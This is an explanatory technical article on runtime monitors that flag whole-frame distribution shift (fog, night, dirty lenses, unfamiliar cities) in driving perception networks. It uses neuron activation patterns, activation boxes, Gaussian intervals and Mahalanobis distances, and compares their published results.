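# Detecting whole-frame distribution shift from neural network activations in driving perception

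## What a whole-frame shift monitor is and what it watches

A shift monitor is a component that runs beside a perception network and raises an alarm when the whole input looks unlike the network's training data. In driving, the perception network takes in camera frames or lidar scans (clouds of points measured with laser pulses) and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a class such as car or pedestrian. Engineers train the network on a finite set of recordings. When the input shows weather, lighting or places missing from those recordings, the network still outputs a list in the same format.

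That list may show no sign of an error. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the output was a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. This is a toy case, but driving detectors compute their class scores in much the same way. The vehicle also can't check the list for errors directly, because it has no ground truth on the road. A missed pedestrian is simply absent from the output, and a ghost object looks like any other. Error detection therefore relies on indirect signs, of which Cheng and colleagues list four: disagreement with a second sensor, physical implausibility, inconsistency over time, and oddities in the network's decision mechanism. A whole-frame shift monitor checks how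 closely the current frame resembles a body of reference data, usually by using activations inside a neural network.

### Where a monitor can read

A camera picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, sometimes after software has removed noise from it. The network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. If *x* is the picture and *f*ₗ the computation of layer *l*, the activations *z*ₗ follow step by step:

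*z*₀ = *x*,  *z*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*z*ₗ₋₁)

In many image networks, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so its activations form a stack of maps, one for each visual pattern the weights pick out. A monitor rarely keeps the whole stack. It usually averages each map into one number, and the list of these averages is the frame's feature vector. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes early layers as holding much of the picture's raw detail and later layers as closer to its interpretation. The last layers turn activations into candidate boxes with class scores, and a final step removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. Many lidar networks first sort the points into grid cells, and then their layers work in the same way.

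A monitor can read from this chain at the input, the activations or the output, and the survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups published methods this way. An input monitor may use plain statistics such as brightness and noise, or an autoencoder, a network trained to copy its input that tends to copy unfamiliar pictures badly. Plain statistics work well for detecting sensor defects and lighting changes, but poorly for new kinds of object. Input monitors are also independent of the perception network, which Ferreira and colleagues consider both an advantage and a drawback. The drawback is that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features, so an autoencoder may struggle with different frames from those that trouble the detector. Activations reflect the detector's own processing of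 the frame, but there is no agreed rule for choosing the layer, and reading many layers takes computing time. Output monitors need little computation, but they rely on outputs that can be overconfident, as in the digit example.

Schotschneider and colleagues give activation monitors their highest mark for out-of-distribution errors, above output monitors and well above input monitors. They based that mark on reading sixteen published methods, not on testing them under common conditions. Ferreira and colleagues declined to rank the methods. The published evaluations use different procedures and have conflicting results, and in an earlier comparison, Ferreira's group found that several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite doing well in their original papers.

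Papers in this literature label monitors in conflicting ways. Ferreira and colleagues call a monitor internal when the perception network itself learns to report its failures, and external when a separate component reports them, so a separate component that reads activations is external. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides detectors into filters, which use the monitored model's features and so count as part of it, and wrappers, which put a second algorithm around the model. The same activation monitor seems to be a filter by that definition.

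### Fog, night, a dirty lens and an Indian city

Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes recorded in clear weather, mostly in German cities. A detector trained on it may receive kinds of frame that the collection does not contain, such as ones taken in fog, at night, through a dirty lens or on a street in an Indian city.

Fog and night are covariate shifts, which change how the input looks but not the set of object classes. Hodge and colleagues, who give the example of a model trained by day and deployed at night, describe this as a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, while *p*(*y* | *x*), the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. Treating *p*(*y* | *x*) as fixed is an idealisation, because in fog so thick that no annotator could tell whether a car is there, the labels also become guesswork.

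Dirt on the lens belongs with fog and night because it changes the image but not the street. It fits less neatly, though, because it may cover only a corner of the frame. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) orders difficult situations by how hard they are to detect. It places changes of weather, time of day and location at the "domain level", separate from pixel-level outliers, which may be local or global. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists dirt on the lens with overexposure among the pixel-based cases. The remedy is the same under either classification, but a smear over a tenth of the image will probably change an average over the image less than fog does.

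The Indian city mixes two kinds of shift. Light, road surfaces and buildings look different, and some vehicles, such as auto-rickshaws, have no class in Cityscapes. The appearance of object classes or scene types absent from training is a semantic shift. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from Indian roads as a test that combines both shifts. Ferreira and colleagues instead call absent classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known classes with unfamiliar attributes or surroundings, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained in summer, or an overturned truck.

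Suppose a dog crosses a German street in clear weather. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, but nearly everything else in the frame is familiar. An object-level detector should mark the dog. A frame-level monitor returns one result for the whole frame, and the dog may be too small to change it. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) treat semantic shift as mostly local and covariate shift as a property of the entire sensor frame. They use a pixel-level detector for unknown objects and a single score per frame for covariate shift, a task they call "Global OOD Detection". The split is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because a frame-level score can also respond to unknown objects, although a high score does not show where in the frame the problem is.

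### Unlike what?

A frame is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and out of distribution (OOD) otherwise. There are at least three sensible choices of reference data for the German detector, and the same frame can be in-distribution under one and OOD under another. Suppose that the designers intend the car for German roads by day and night, in any weather, with a clean lens, and that it spent last month, a foggy November, driving by day.

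| Frame | Against the training set | Against the intended conditions | Against last month's driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | out | in | in |
| Night | out | in | out |
| Dirty lens | out | out | out |
| Indian city | out | out | out |

When the training set is the reference, whether a frame counts as shifted depends on what that set contains. Schmidt and colleagues argue that fog is no longer a shift once engineers add foggy frames to the training data. They therefore object to catalogues of "difficult" scenes based on human judgement. One such catalogue lists traffic jams as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler have self-driving systems that operate only in traffic jams.

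The intended conditions are called the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap between this domain and what a network has learned with a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images lies inside it, but the network may not have learned it. Training data can also include images from outside the domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a runway detector for landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64%, fell inside the approach path the researchers had specified, and they discarded the rest before training. In driving, such a comparison is often impossible because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, nobody has written the domain down completely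 and it exists only implicitly in the collected data. A monitor fitted to those data therefore cannot distinguish conditions that the data collection missed from conditions outside the domain.

Last month's driving is a good reference for detecting changes, such as a camera slipping in its mount, but a poor one for judging whether the detector has been trained to handle the current conditions. In the example, a monitor using this reference would raise no alarm in fog, even though the detector's training set contains no fog.

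A monitor can be designed to detect unfamiliar input or to detect perception errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Dario and colleagues argue that every monitor that reads activations is an error detector, because an unusual activation can come from an unusual frame or from the network misreading an ordinary one. How far this is right depends on how well the monitors' scores predict errors.

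### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Whatever it reads, the monitor reduces each frame to a novelty score, a number that rises as the frame looks less like the reference data. A very simple score needs only the average feature vector of the reference frames, *m*. For a new frame with feature vector *v*, it is

*s* = 1 − cos(*v*, *m*)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they turn apart. The monitor raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. Keser and colleagues use the cosine itself, so that high values mean familiar, and Schmidt and colleagues likewise accept a frame when its score is above the threshold. The two conventions are equivalent, but a reader has to check the sign before comparing scores.

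Nearly every evaluation uses two measures, one of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted frame has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ordinary frame. A value of 1 means that every shifted frame scores higher than every ordinary frame, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores but less informative about decisions in a car, which require one.

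FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", does use a specific threshold. Keser and colleagues count ordinary frames as the positives, so a false positive is a missed shift rather than a false alarm. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary frames, and FPR95 is the share of shifted frames it also accepts. For example, given 1,000 ordinary frames and 1,000 foggy ones, the monitor accepts 950 of the ordinary frames and raises 50 false alarms. If it also accepts 360 of the foggy frames, FPR95 is 0.36. Keser and colleagues report that figure for one of their best monitors on light synthetic fog and 0 for the same monitor on dense synthetic fog, so an FPR95 value describes a monitor's performance on a particular type and strength of shift.

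A monitor can have the same AUROC on two datasets but very different FPR95s. In the same study, another monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on two sets of frames containing objects foreign to Cityscapes, but its FPR95 was 0.23 on the set with real road hazards and 0.53 on the set with synthetic insertions. AUROC didn't reflect this more than twofold difference in misses because it summarises the whole range of thresholds, including many that no engineer would choose.

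FPR95 also fixes the false alarm rate at 5% of ordinary frames for every monitor, so a better score does not mean fewer false alarms. For a camera that delivers ten frames a second, that is an average of one false alarm every two seconds of ordinary driving. Hodge and colleagues sensibly advise developers to state requirements in numbers, as a specific false positive rate at a specific true positive rate. Such a requirement is still ambiguous unless it specifies which frames are the positives. If the positives are the shifted frames, FPR95 instead measures the share of ordinary frames that raise false alarms when the monitor catches 95% of shifts.

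### From a score to a working monitor

Missed shifts can have consequences on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's driver assistance system. The system has a component that is meant to detect when conditions degrade its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the component might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. NHTSA's definition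 of reduced visibility excludes darkness that headlights can clear, but a well-lit road at night would still be a covariate shift for a detector trained only on daytime images.

The first step in building a monitor is to choose a score. The next is to check it against perception errors, because a score can separate fog from clear weather perfectly and still cause alarms in fog that the detector handles well. It makes sense to set a threshold only after this check, using ordinary driving data that was not used to fit the score. Single-frame scores fluctuate, so most designs would combine several over time, which makes the result steadier but delays it. The last step is to test the monitor on benchmark shifts to find misses and on long stretches of ordinary driving to find false alarms.

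## Monitors that store patterns of active neurons

A very simple score uses only which neurons respond, not how strongly. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed it in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* for classifiers, networks that assign one class to each image. A neuron in a ReLU layer is either off (zero) or on (positive). The combination of on and off neurons near the output is a rough record of how the network reached its decision. If that combination never occurred in training, the training data may contain no similar case.

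### Recording and comparing patterns

The engineer builds the monitor after training and leaves the network unchanged. The first step is to choose a layer near the output. The training images then go through the network once more, and for each image that the network classifies correctly, the monitor records one bit per neuron:

*b*ᵢ = 1 if *a*ᵢ > 0, otherwise *b*ᵢ = 0

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. Each class has its own set of patterns. In operation, the network predicts a class, and the monitor looks for the new image's pattern in the set for that class.

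The monitor accepts near matches as well as exact ones, because accepting only exact matches would be too strict. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. The monitor accepts an image if the Hamming distance between its pattern and at least one stored pattern is no more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, the stored patterns for "car" are 1010 and 1011, and the tolerance is one bit. A new image with the pattern 0010 differs from 1010 only in the first neuron, so the monitor accepts it. The pattern 1101 differs from 1010 in three positions and from 1011 in two, so the monitor raises an alarm. With a tolerance of two bits, it would accept this pattern too. In a layer this small, the monitor soon accepts nearly every pattern as the tolerance increases. Of the 16 possible patterns, it accepts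 two with exact matching, eight with a tolerance of one bit and 14 with a tolerance of two.

Comparing each new pattern with tens of thousands of stored ones takes time, so Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store the set as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart with one yes-or-no question per neuron in which identical branches merge. In the example, the diagram checks that neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off and neuron 3 is on, and rejects the pattern if any check fails. It skips neuron 4 because the set contains the pattern both with that neuron on and with it off. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, so its time grows only linearly with the number of neurons, however many patterns the set contains. The tolerance is also easy to widen. For each neuron, the software creates a copy of the diagram that ignores that neuron, and then it merges the copies. The copy that ignores neuron 1 accepts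 0010.

The diagram's weakness is its size, which depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, but others ran out of 8 GB of memory with a layer of only 84 neurons. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later design by Olber and colleagues that does not use the diagram. It stores the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor, which compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel. Olber's group also applied the idea to convolutional layers by pooling each map into one number and converting that number to a bit.

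### What tolerance and extra neurons cost

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on two image collections. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they monitored all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer. For GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and used 21 of 84 neurons. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so there was no deliberate shift. They measured how often the monitor raised an alarm on ordinary images and how many of those alarms were for images the network had misclassified.

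| Test images | Tolerance (bits) | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that fell on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A wider tolerance makes alarms rarer and more trustworthy, but the monitor also misses more errors, which the table does not show. The digit network misread 119 of 10,000 images. With exact matching, the monitor raised 766 alarms and caught 82 of the 119 errors. With a tolerance of two bits, it raised only 60 alarms but caught only 19 errors, so the share it missed rose from 31% to 84%. The stop sign results look better, since alarms fell by 86% while the number of errors caught fell by only a quarter. However, the percentages are consistent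 with a sample of just 240 images, in which case the final 54.54% would be six errors among eleven alarms.

The number of neurons matters as much as the tolerance. Forty neurons have 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and 60,000 training digits can fill at most 60,000 of them. If real patterns did not cluster heavily, nearly every new image would raise an alarm. Even with clustering, adding a neuron at a fixed tolerance can add alarms but never remove them, because the extra position cannot reduce the distance to any stored pattern. Suppose that each neuron of an ordinary image has a 2% chance, independent of the others, of differing from the closest stored pattern. With exact matching, the monitor would raise an alarm on 55% of ordinary images with 40 neurons, 82% with 84 neurons and 98% with 200. Independence is unrealistic, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it,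 and perception networks often have hundreds of feature maps in a single layer.

One remedy is to monitor fewer neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitor only those with the most influence on the class score, measured by the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's activation. For the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight between the neuron and the output. The monitor then can't detect a change that appears only in the discarded neurons. This matters more for detecting shift than for detecting classification errors, because fog might well alter neurons that have little influence on the class.

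### Storing ranges instead of bits

An on/off pattern doesn't distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 10. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores the smallest and largest activation of each neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. If the training images of a class gave activations from 0.02 to 0.04 in one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in another, the box is a rectangle, and a new image with activations of 0.03 and 0.9 falls outside it, even though both neurons are on, as they were in training.

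A single box can enclose a lot of empty space, such as the gap between two groups of training images in opposite corners. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the activations of each class into clusters and fit one box to each cluster. An image passes if its activations lie in any box of the predicted class. Enlarging the boxes by a chosen factor reduces false alarms, as the Hamming tolerance does for on/off patterns. A box stores only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images, and works with any activation function. Monitoring 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer.

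Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and used the remaining classes as unknown objects. They measured detection and false alarm rates for different numbers of known classes. In one test with five known and five unknown digits, they had to enlarge the boxes by 9% to remove every false alarm. They also tried octagons, which fit more tightly than boxes because they add constraints on each pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms and about a sixtieth of the computing time.

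*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) also stores patterns, but uses two bits per neuron. It divides each neuron's values into four intervals, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. This records how strongly each neuron activates while keeping the combinations of values across neurons, which a single box does not store. However, the Hamming distance no longer measures how far a value has moved. Moving from the second interval to the third (01 to 10) changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third (00 to 10) changes only one. The decision diagram also needs two binary variables per neuron, which halves the number of neurons that fit within its limit.

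### What the "sound guarantee" covers

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that their monitor has an advantage over statistical methods. The stored set contains every pattern recorded in training, so any pattern the monitor reports as unseen was not among them. They call this a "sure guarantee" and expect it to make certification easier.

The guarantee is only that a recorded training image can never raise an alarm. The method does not record training images that the network misclassified, which were 0.66% in the case of the digits. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms on new ordinary images. With exact matching, the stop sign monitor accepts every correctly classified stop sign in the training set, but it raised an alarm on 32.92% of new images from the same collection because their patterns had not been recorded. Nor does the guarantee limit the number of misses, because an unfamiliar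 image can produce a familiar pattern.

For boxes, Henzinger and colleagues prove the stronger result that every alarm is genuine once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because it already rules out ordinary inputs outside the boxes, and no finite set of recordings can confirm it. To simulate convergence, they added the known classes of the test set to the data for building the boxes and then tested on the same images. The false alarms disappeared, which was guaranteed because the boxes had been built to include those images.

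On a laboratory race track, Cheng found that small changes in daylight caused false alarms in a monitor for a network that turned camera images into waypoints. The rate was around 1% in some cases, which he considered unacceptable for automated driving. His robust construction extends the guarantee to a neighbourhood of each training image. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's activation, rather than a single value, when every input value may change by up to a small amount Δ. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and a training image gives *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.8. The result is 0.2, so the neuron is on. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the result can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5, so the neuron could be on or off. The monitor stores "don't care" for this neuron and accepts both. For a box monitor, the same bounds widen the box.

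When the robust monitor raises an alarm, every recorded training image is guaranteed to differ from the new one by more than Δ in at least one input value. The engineer can also apply Δ to the activations of an earlier layer instead of the pixels. The guarantee helps prevent false alarms from sensor noise and slight changes in light. It helps much less in ordinary driving, because when the car moves forward a metre, edges shift across the image and many pixels change by far more than a small Δ. A large Δ would cover these changes, but it would make the bounds so loose that the monitor would accept almost anything.

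On the track, the robust version reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. If these are shares of frames, a camera recording ten frames a second would average one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but he gives no rates. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms gave few warnings of any kind.

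### Counting the neurons outside their usual range

Boxes are sensitive to outliers, because one extreme training image stretches a range for good. Gaussian intervals avoid this by describing what is usual for a neuron instead of everything it has ever done. Hashemi's group introduced them for classifiers in 2021. For each neuron, the monitor computes the mean *μ*ᵢ and standard deviation *σ*ᵢ of the activations on reference images and accepts values in the interval

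[*μ*ᵢ − *kσ*ᵢ, *μ*ᵢ + *kσ*ᵢ]

with *k* close to 2. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the interval contains about 95% of them. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues criticises this kind of assumption and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution but promises only 75% within two standard deviations.

Either way, the guarantee for training images no longer holds. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, an ordinary image would have around 50 outside their intervals. The monitor therefore uses the share of neurons outside their intervals as the novelty score. This score is more useful than the yes-or-no answer of the original boxes because engineers can set a threshold on it afterwards.

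The intervals treat each neuron separately, so they lose information about combinations of activations. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, recovered some of this information by clustering the activations first, as for boxes, and fitting intervals to each cluster. They set the thresholds so that 10% of correctly classified ordinary images raised an alarm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the clustered monitor detected 21.7% of the ordinary images that the network misclassified. The earlier Gaussian monitor, which read a different layer, detected 10.8%, barely above the 10% alarm rate on correctly classified images. On the traffic signs, the clustered monitor detected 49.9% and the earlier one 41.1%.

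In the same experiments, restricting the clustered monitor to the most influential quarter of the neurons lowered detection only slightly on average, but the effect varied a lot with the kind of input. Detection fell from 21.7% to 19.6% for misclassified ordinary photographs, from 17.0% to 12.1% for misclassified blurred photographs, and from 20% to 12% for photographs from a related collection with other classes. It rose from 15% to 21% for pictures of textures.

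*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of the box monitor that also uses a count. It scores an image by the number of monitored values outside the box that fits it best. It includes convolutional layers, summarising each map by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is positive. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.945 against very different images, such as digits and textures, and 0.907 against similar photographs of other classes. Adding four layers to the last hidden layer again had mixed effects on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It raised the AUROC against very different images from 0.835 to 0.899, but lowered it against similar ones from 0.796 to 0.762. None of these tests used driving data.

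*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) keeps whole activation vectors instead of ranges. For each class, it stores the most typical tenth of the training vectors and measures the average distance from a new vector to them. It sets its threshold by comparing the distances among correctly classified training images with the distances from those images to misclassified ones. The two groups of distances overlap because some misclassified images lie closer to typical correctly classified images than other correctly classified images do. This overlap limits any monitor of this kind.

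In 38 experiments with image classifiers, Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with Henzinger's boxes and three monitors based on the network's output. They scored each monitor by the Matthews correlation between its alarms and the network's classification errors, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Boxes and SENA tied for first on images of unknown classes. Boxes also ranked first on changes such as blur, brightness and rotation, but their correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. Both methods raised many alarms on altered images that the network still classified correctly. Those alarms count as errors in this comparison, although a shift monitor should raise them.

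### From one class to a whole driving frame

These classifier monitors all use the predicted class to choose which patterns or ranges to check. A driving frame may contain twenty objects of five classes, so it has no single class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggested applying their method to detectors that divide the image into a grid and make separate proposals in each cell. Their own driving case study avoided the difficulty by monitoring a classifier that picked out the vehicle ahead from a list of detected vehicles and lanes, and they published no alarm rates for it.

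Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, used one Gaussian interval per neuron for all frames instead of separate intervals for each class. They argued that a pedestrian affects only a small and changing part of the network's activations, so an interval for "frames with a pedestrian" would mostly describe the street. Their monitor produces one result per frame. They applied it to PolyYolo, an object detector trained on Cityscapes, and computed the intervals from 500 training images. The monitor reads one of the last two hidden layers, either a batch normalization layer (which rescales activations) or the leaky ReLU layer after it.

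To set the threshold, they ran 100 more Cityscapes images through the monitor as a calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new frame is the share of calibration frames with at least as many neurons outside their intervals. Their formula leaves out the new frame, so the p-value can be zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is 5% or less. They tested the monitor on 100 new Cityscapes frames, altered versions of those frames, and 100 frames each from two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2.

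| Frames | Alarms per 100, leaky ReLU layer | Alarms per 100, batch normalization layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white pixel noise, both strengths | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial change, factor 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| Adversarial change, factor 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
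| Adversarial change, factor 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

An adversarial change is designed to make the network fail. The false alarm rates are close to the intended 5%, although three alarms in 100 frames are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. The detection rates are impressive, but they don't measure danger. PolyYolo's detections dropped sharply even at the weakest Gaussian noise, where the monitor raised only a few more alarms than on clean frames. Hashemi and colleagues consider this case less critical because the network still found large objects. In contrast, the monitor raised an alarm on every KITTI frame, although KITTI also shows ordinary driving in a German city. It was probably responding more to the camera and image processing than to the street. Those detections are correct with Cityscapes as the reference, but a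 monitor that can't tolerate a change of camera would be useless across a fleet with several camera models.

Dropping the classes also makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose 5% of neurons are outside their intervals in an ordinary frame, and a strange object affects 1% of all neurons. Even if the object pushes all of those neurons outside their intervals, the score rises only to just under 6%, which could easily be within the normal variation between frames.

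The alternative is to check each object separately and combine the results. *BAM* (2024) applies box abstractions to each object that a detector proposes, which preserves the classes and locations. Judging the whole frame then requires a rule for combining the results. The obvious rule, raising an alarm if any object fails, increases false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per object and twenty independent objects, 18% of ordinary frames would raise an alarm. Requiring several failures would reduce this, but would again hide a single strange object. Either rule also depends on the detector finding objects to check. In dense fog it may propose none, and the combined monitor would then raise no alarm when one is most needed.

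## Measuring a frame's distance from the training features

A distance in feature space captures the combinations of activations that Gaussian intervals miss. The reference frames form a cloud of feature vectors, and the novelty score measures how far outside the cloud a new frame's vector lies.

### From feature maps to a distance

The engineer starts with a trained detector and a set of reference frames, usually the detector's training images. For each frame, the chosen layer outputs *D* feature maps *F*ᵢ of *H* × *W* positions, whose averages form the feature vector *v*:

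*v*ᵢ = (1/*HW*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*row*, *column*)

From the *N* reference vectors, the engineer computes a mean *m* and a covariance matrix *S*:

*m* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*,  *S* = (1/*N*) Σ (*v* − *m*)(*v* − *m*)ᵀ

The diagonal of *S* contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. In operation, the monitor computes *v* for the new frame and then its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

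*d*(*v*) = √[(*v* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*v* − *m*)]

Multiplying by the inverse of *S* expresses the distance in units of the data's standard deviation in each direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4, because the reference frames often differ from the mean by 2 in the first feature but almost never do in the second.

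Correlation between features matters just as much. If both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.0, and the point (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. Gaussian intervals would accept both points because each value is only one standard deviation from its mean.

With many features, even ordinary frames lie far from the mean. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with *D* degrees of freedom, whose average is *D*. A typical frame in a layer with 512 features therefore has a distance of about 22.6, and a frame very close to the mean would be unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina et al., 2020) uses the chi-square distribution to turn distances into probabilities for image patches of single road users. The accuracy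 of this conversion relies on the features being normally distributed, which network features often aren't, so it is safer to compare a new frame's distance with those of held-out ordinary frames.

The method became popular through work on image classifiers by Lee and colleagues in 2018. They computed a separate mean *m*𝒸 for each class *c* and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, built from each image's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the smallest squared distance to any class mean:

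*s*(*v*) = min over *c* of (*v* − *m*𝒸)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*v* − *m*𝒸)

Lee's group used features from both low and high layers. Müller and Hein (2025) say in *Mahalanobis++* that later work has settled on the last features before the class scores. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant from 2021, also fits one Gaussian to all classes together and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian from the class-based distance.

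### Layer and pooling

Blur and noise alter edges and textures, which early layers respond to, while a new type of scene may show up only in late layers. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-image monitors on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, corrupted at five strengths. Some of these monitors used normalizing flows, which are networks that estimate how probable a feature vector is. At the greatest strength, flows using the first three stages of a backbone had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the last two stages. At the lowest strength, both were at chance. These results favour early layers for detecting image degradation, but the test contained no new classes or scene types.

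A monitor can read several layers as a compromise, though adding layers had mixed effects on the box monitor of Yahiaoui and colleagues. If an engineer chooses the layer by testing on foggy frames, that also tunes the monitor to fog, so the engineer should test the monitor on another kind of shift before trusting the choice.

Averaging each map over the whole image hides local changes. Suppose dirt covers a sixteenth of the image and raises a feature there by eight times the standard deviation of its frame average. The frame average moves by only half a standard deviation. Grid pooling divides the image into cells, for example four by four, and averages within each, so the dirty cell keeps the full change. That change will be less than eight of the cell's own standard deviations, because averages over small cells vary more from frame to frame than averages over the image. The vector also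 becomes sixteen times as long. With 512 maps, it has 8,192 entries, and its covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each cell and taking the largest distance would take less computation, but it would ignore how the cells vary together.

Other summaries keep more than the average. Gram matrices record how strongly pairs of feature maps respond together, and activation histograms record how often activations fall into each range of values. Becker and colleagues compared both with distance scores on the features of YOLOv10-m, an object detector:

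| Score | AUROC, weakest corruption | AUROC, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Gram matrices | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Activation histograms | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The richer summaries are clearly better against strong corruption. Against weak corruption, all four are poor and the differences are small.

### A frame score without a frame class

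Lee's formula assumes a classifier. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that work on such scores has considered networks in which one feature describes the whole input, whereas detection methods apply the scores to each detected object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to extract a detected object's features and measure their distance to the closest class-conditional Gaussian. Nitsch and colleagues' patches are a similar case. To judge the whole frame, a monitor then has to pool the distances, which raises the same difficulties as pooling box checks.

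The simplest solution is to drop the classes and fit one mean and one covariance matrix to the pooled vectors of all frames. These then describe street scenes instead of cars or pedestrians. If the reference data are labelled by scene type, such as motorway, tunnel or city centre, the scene types could replace Lee's classes.

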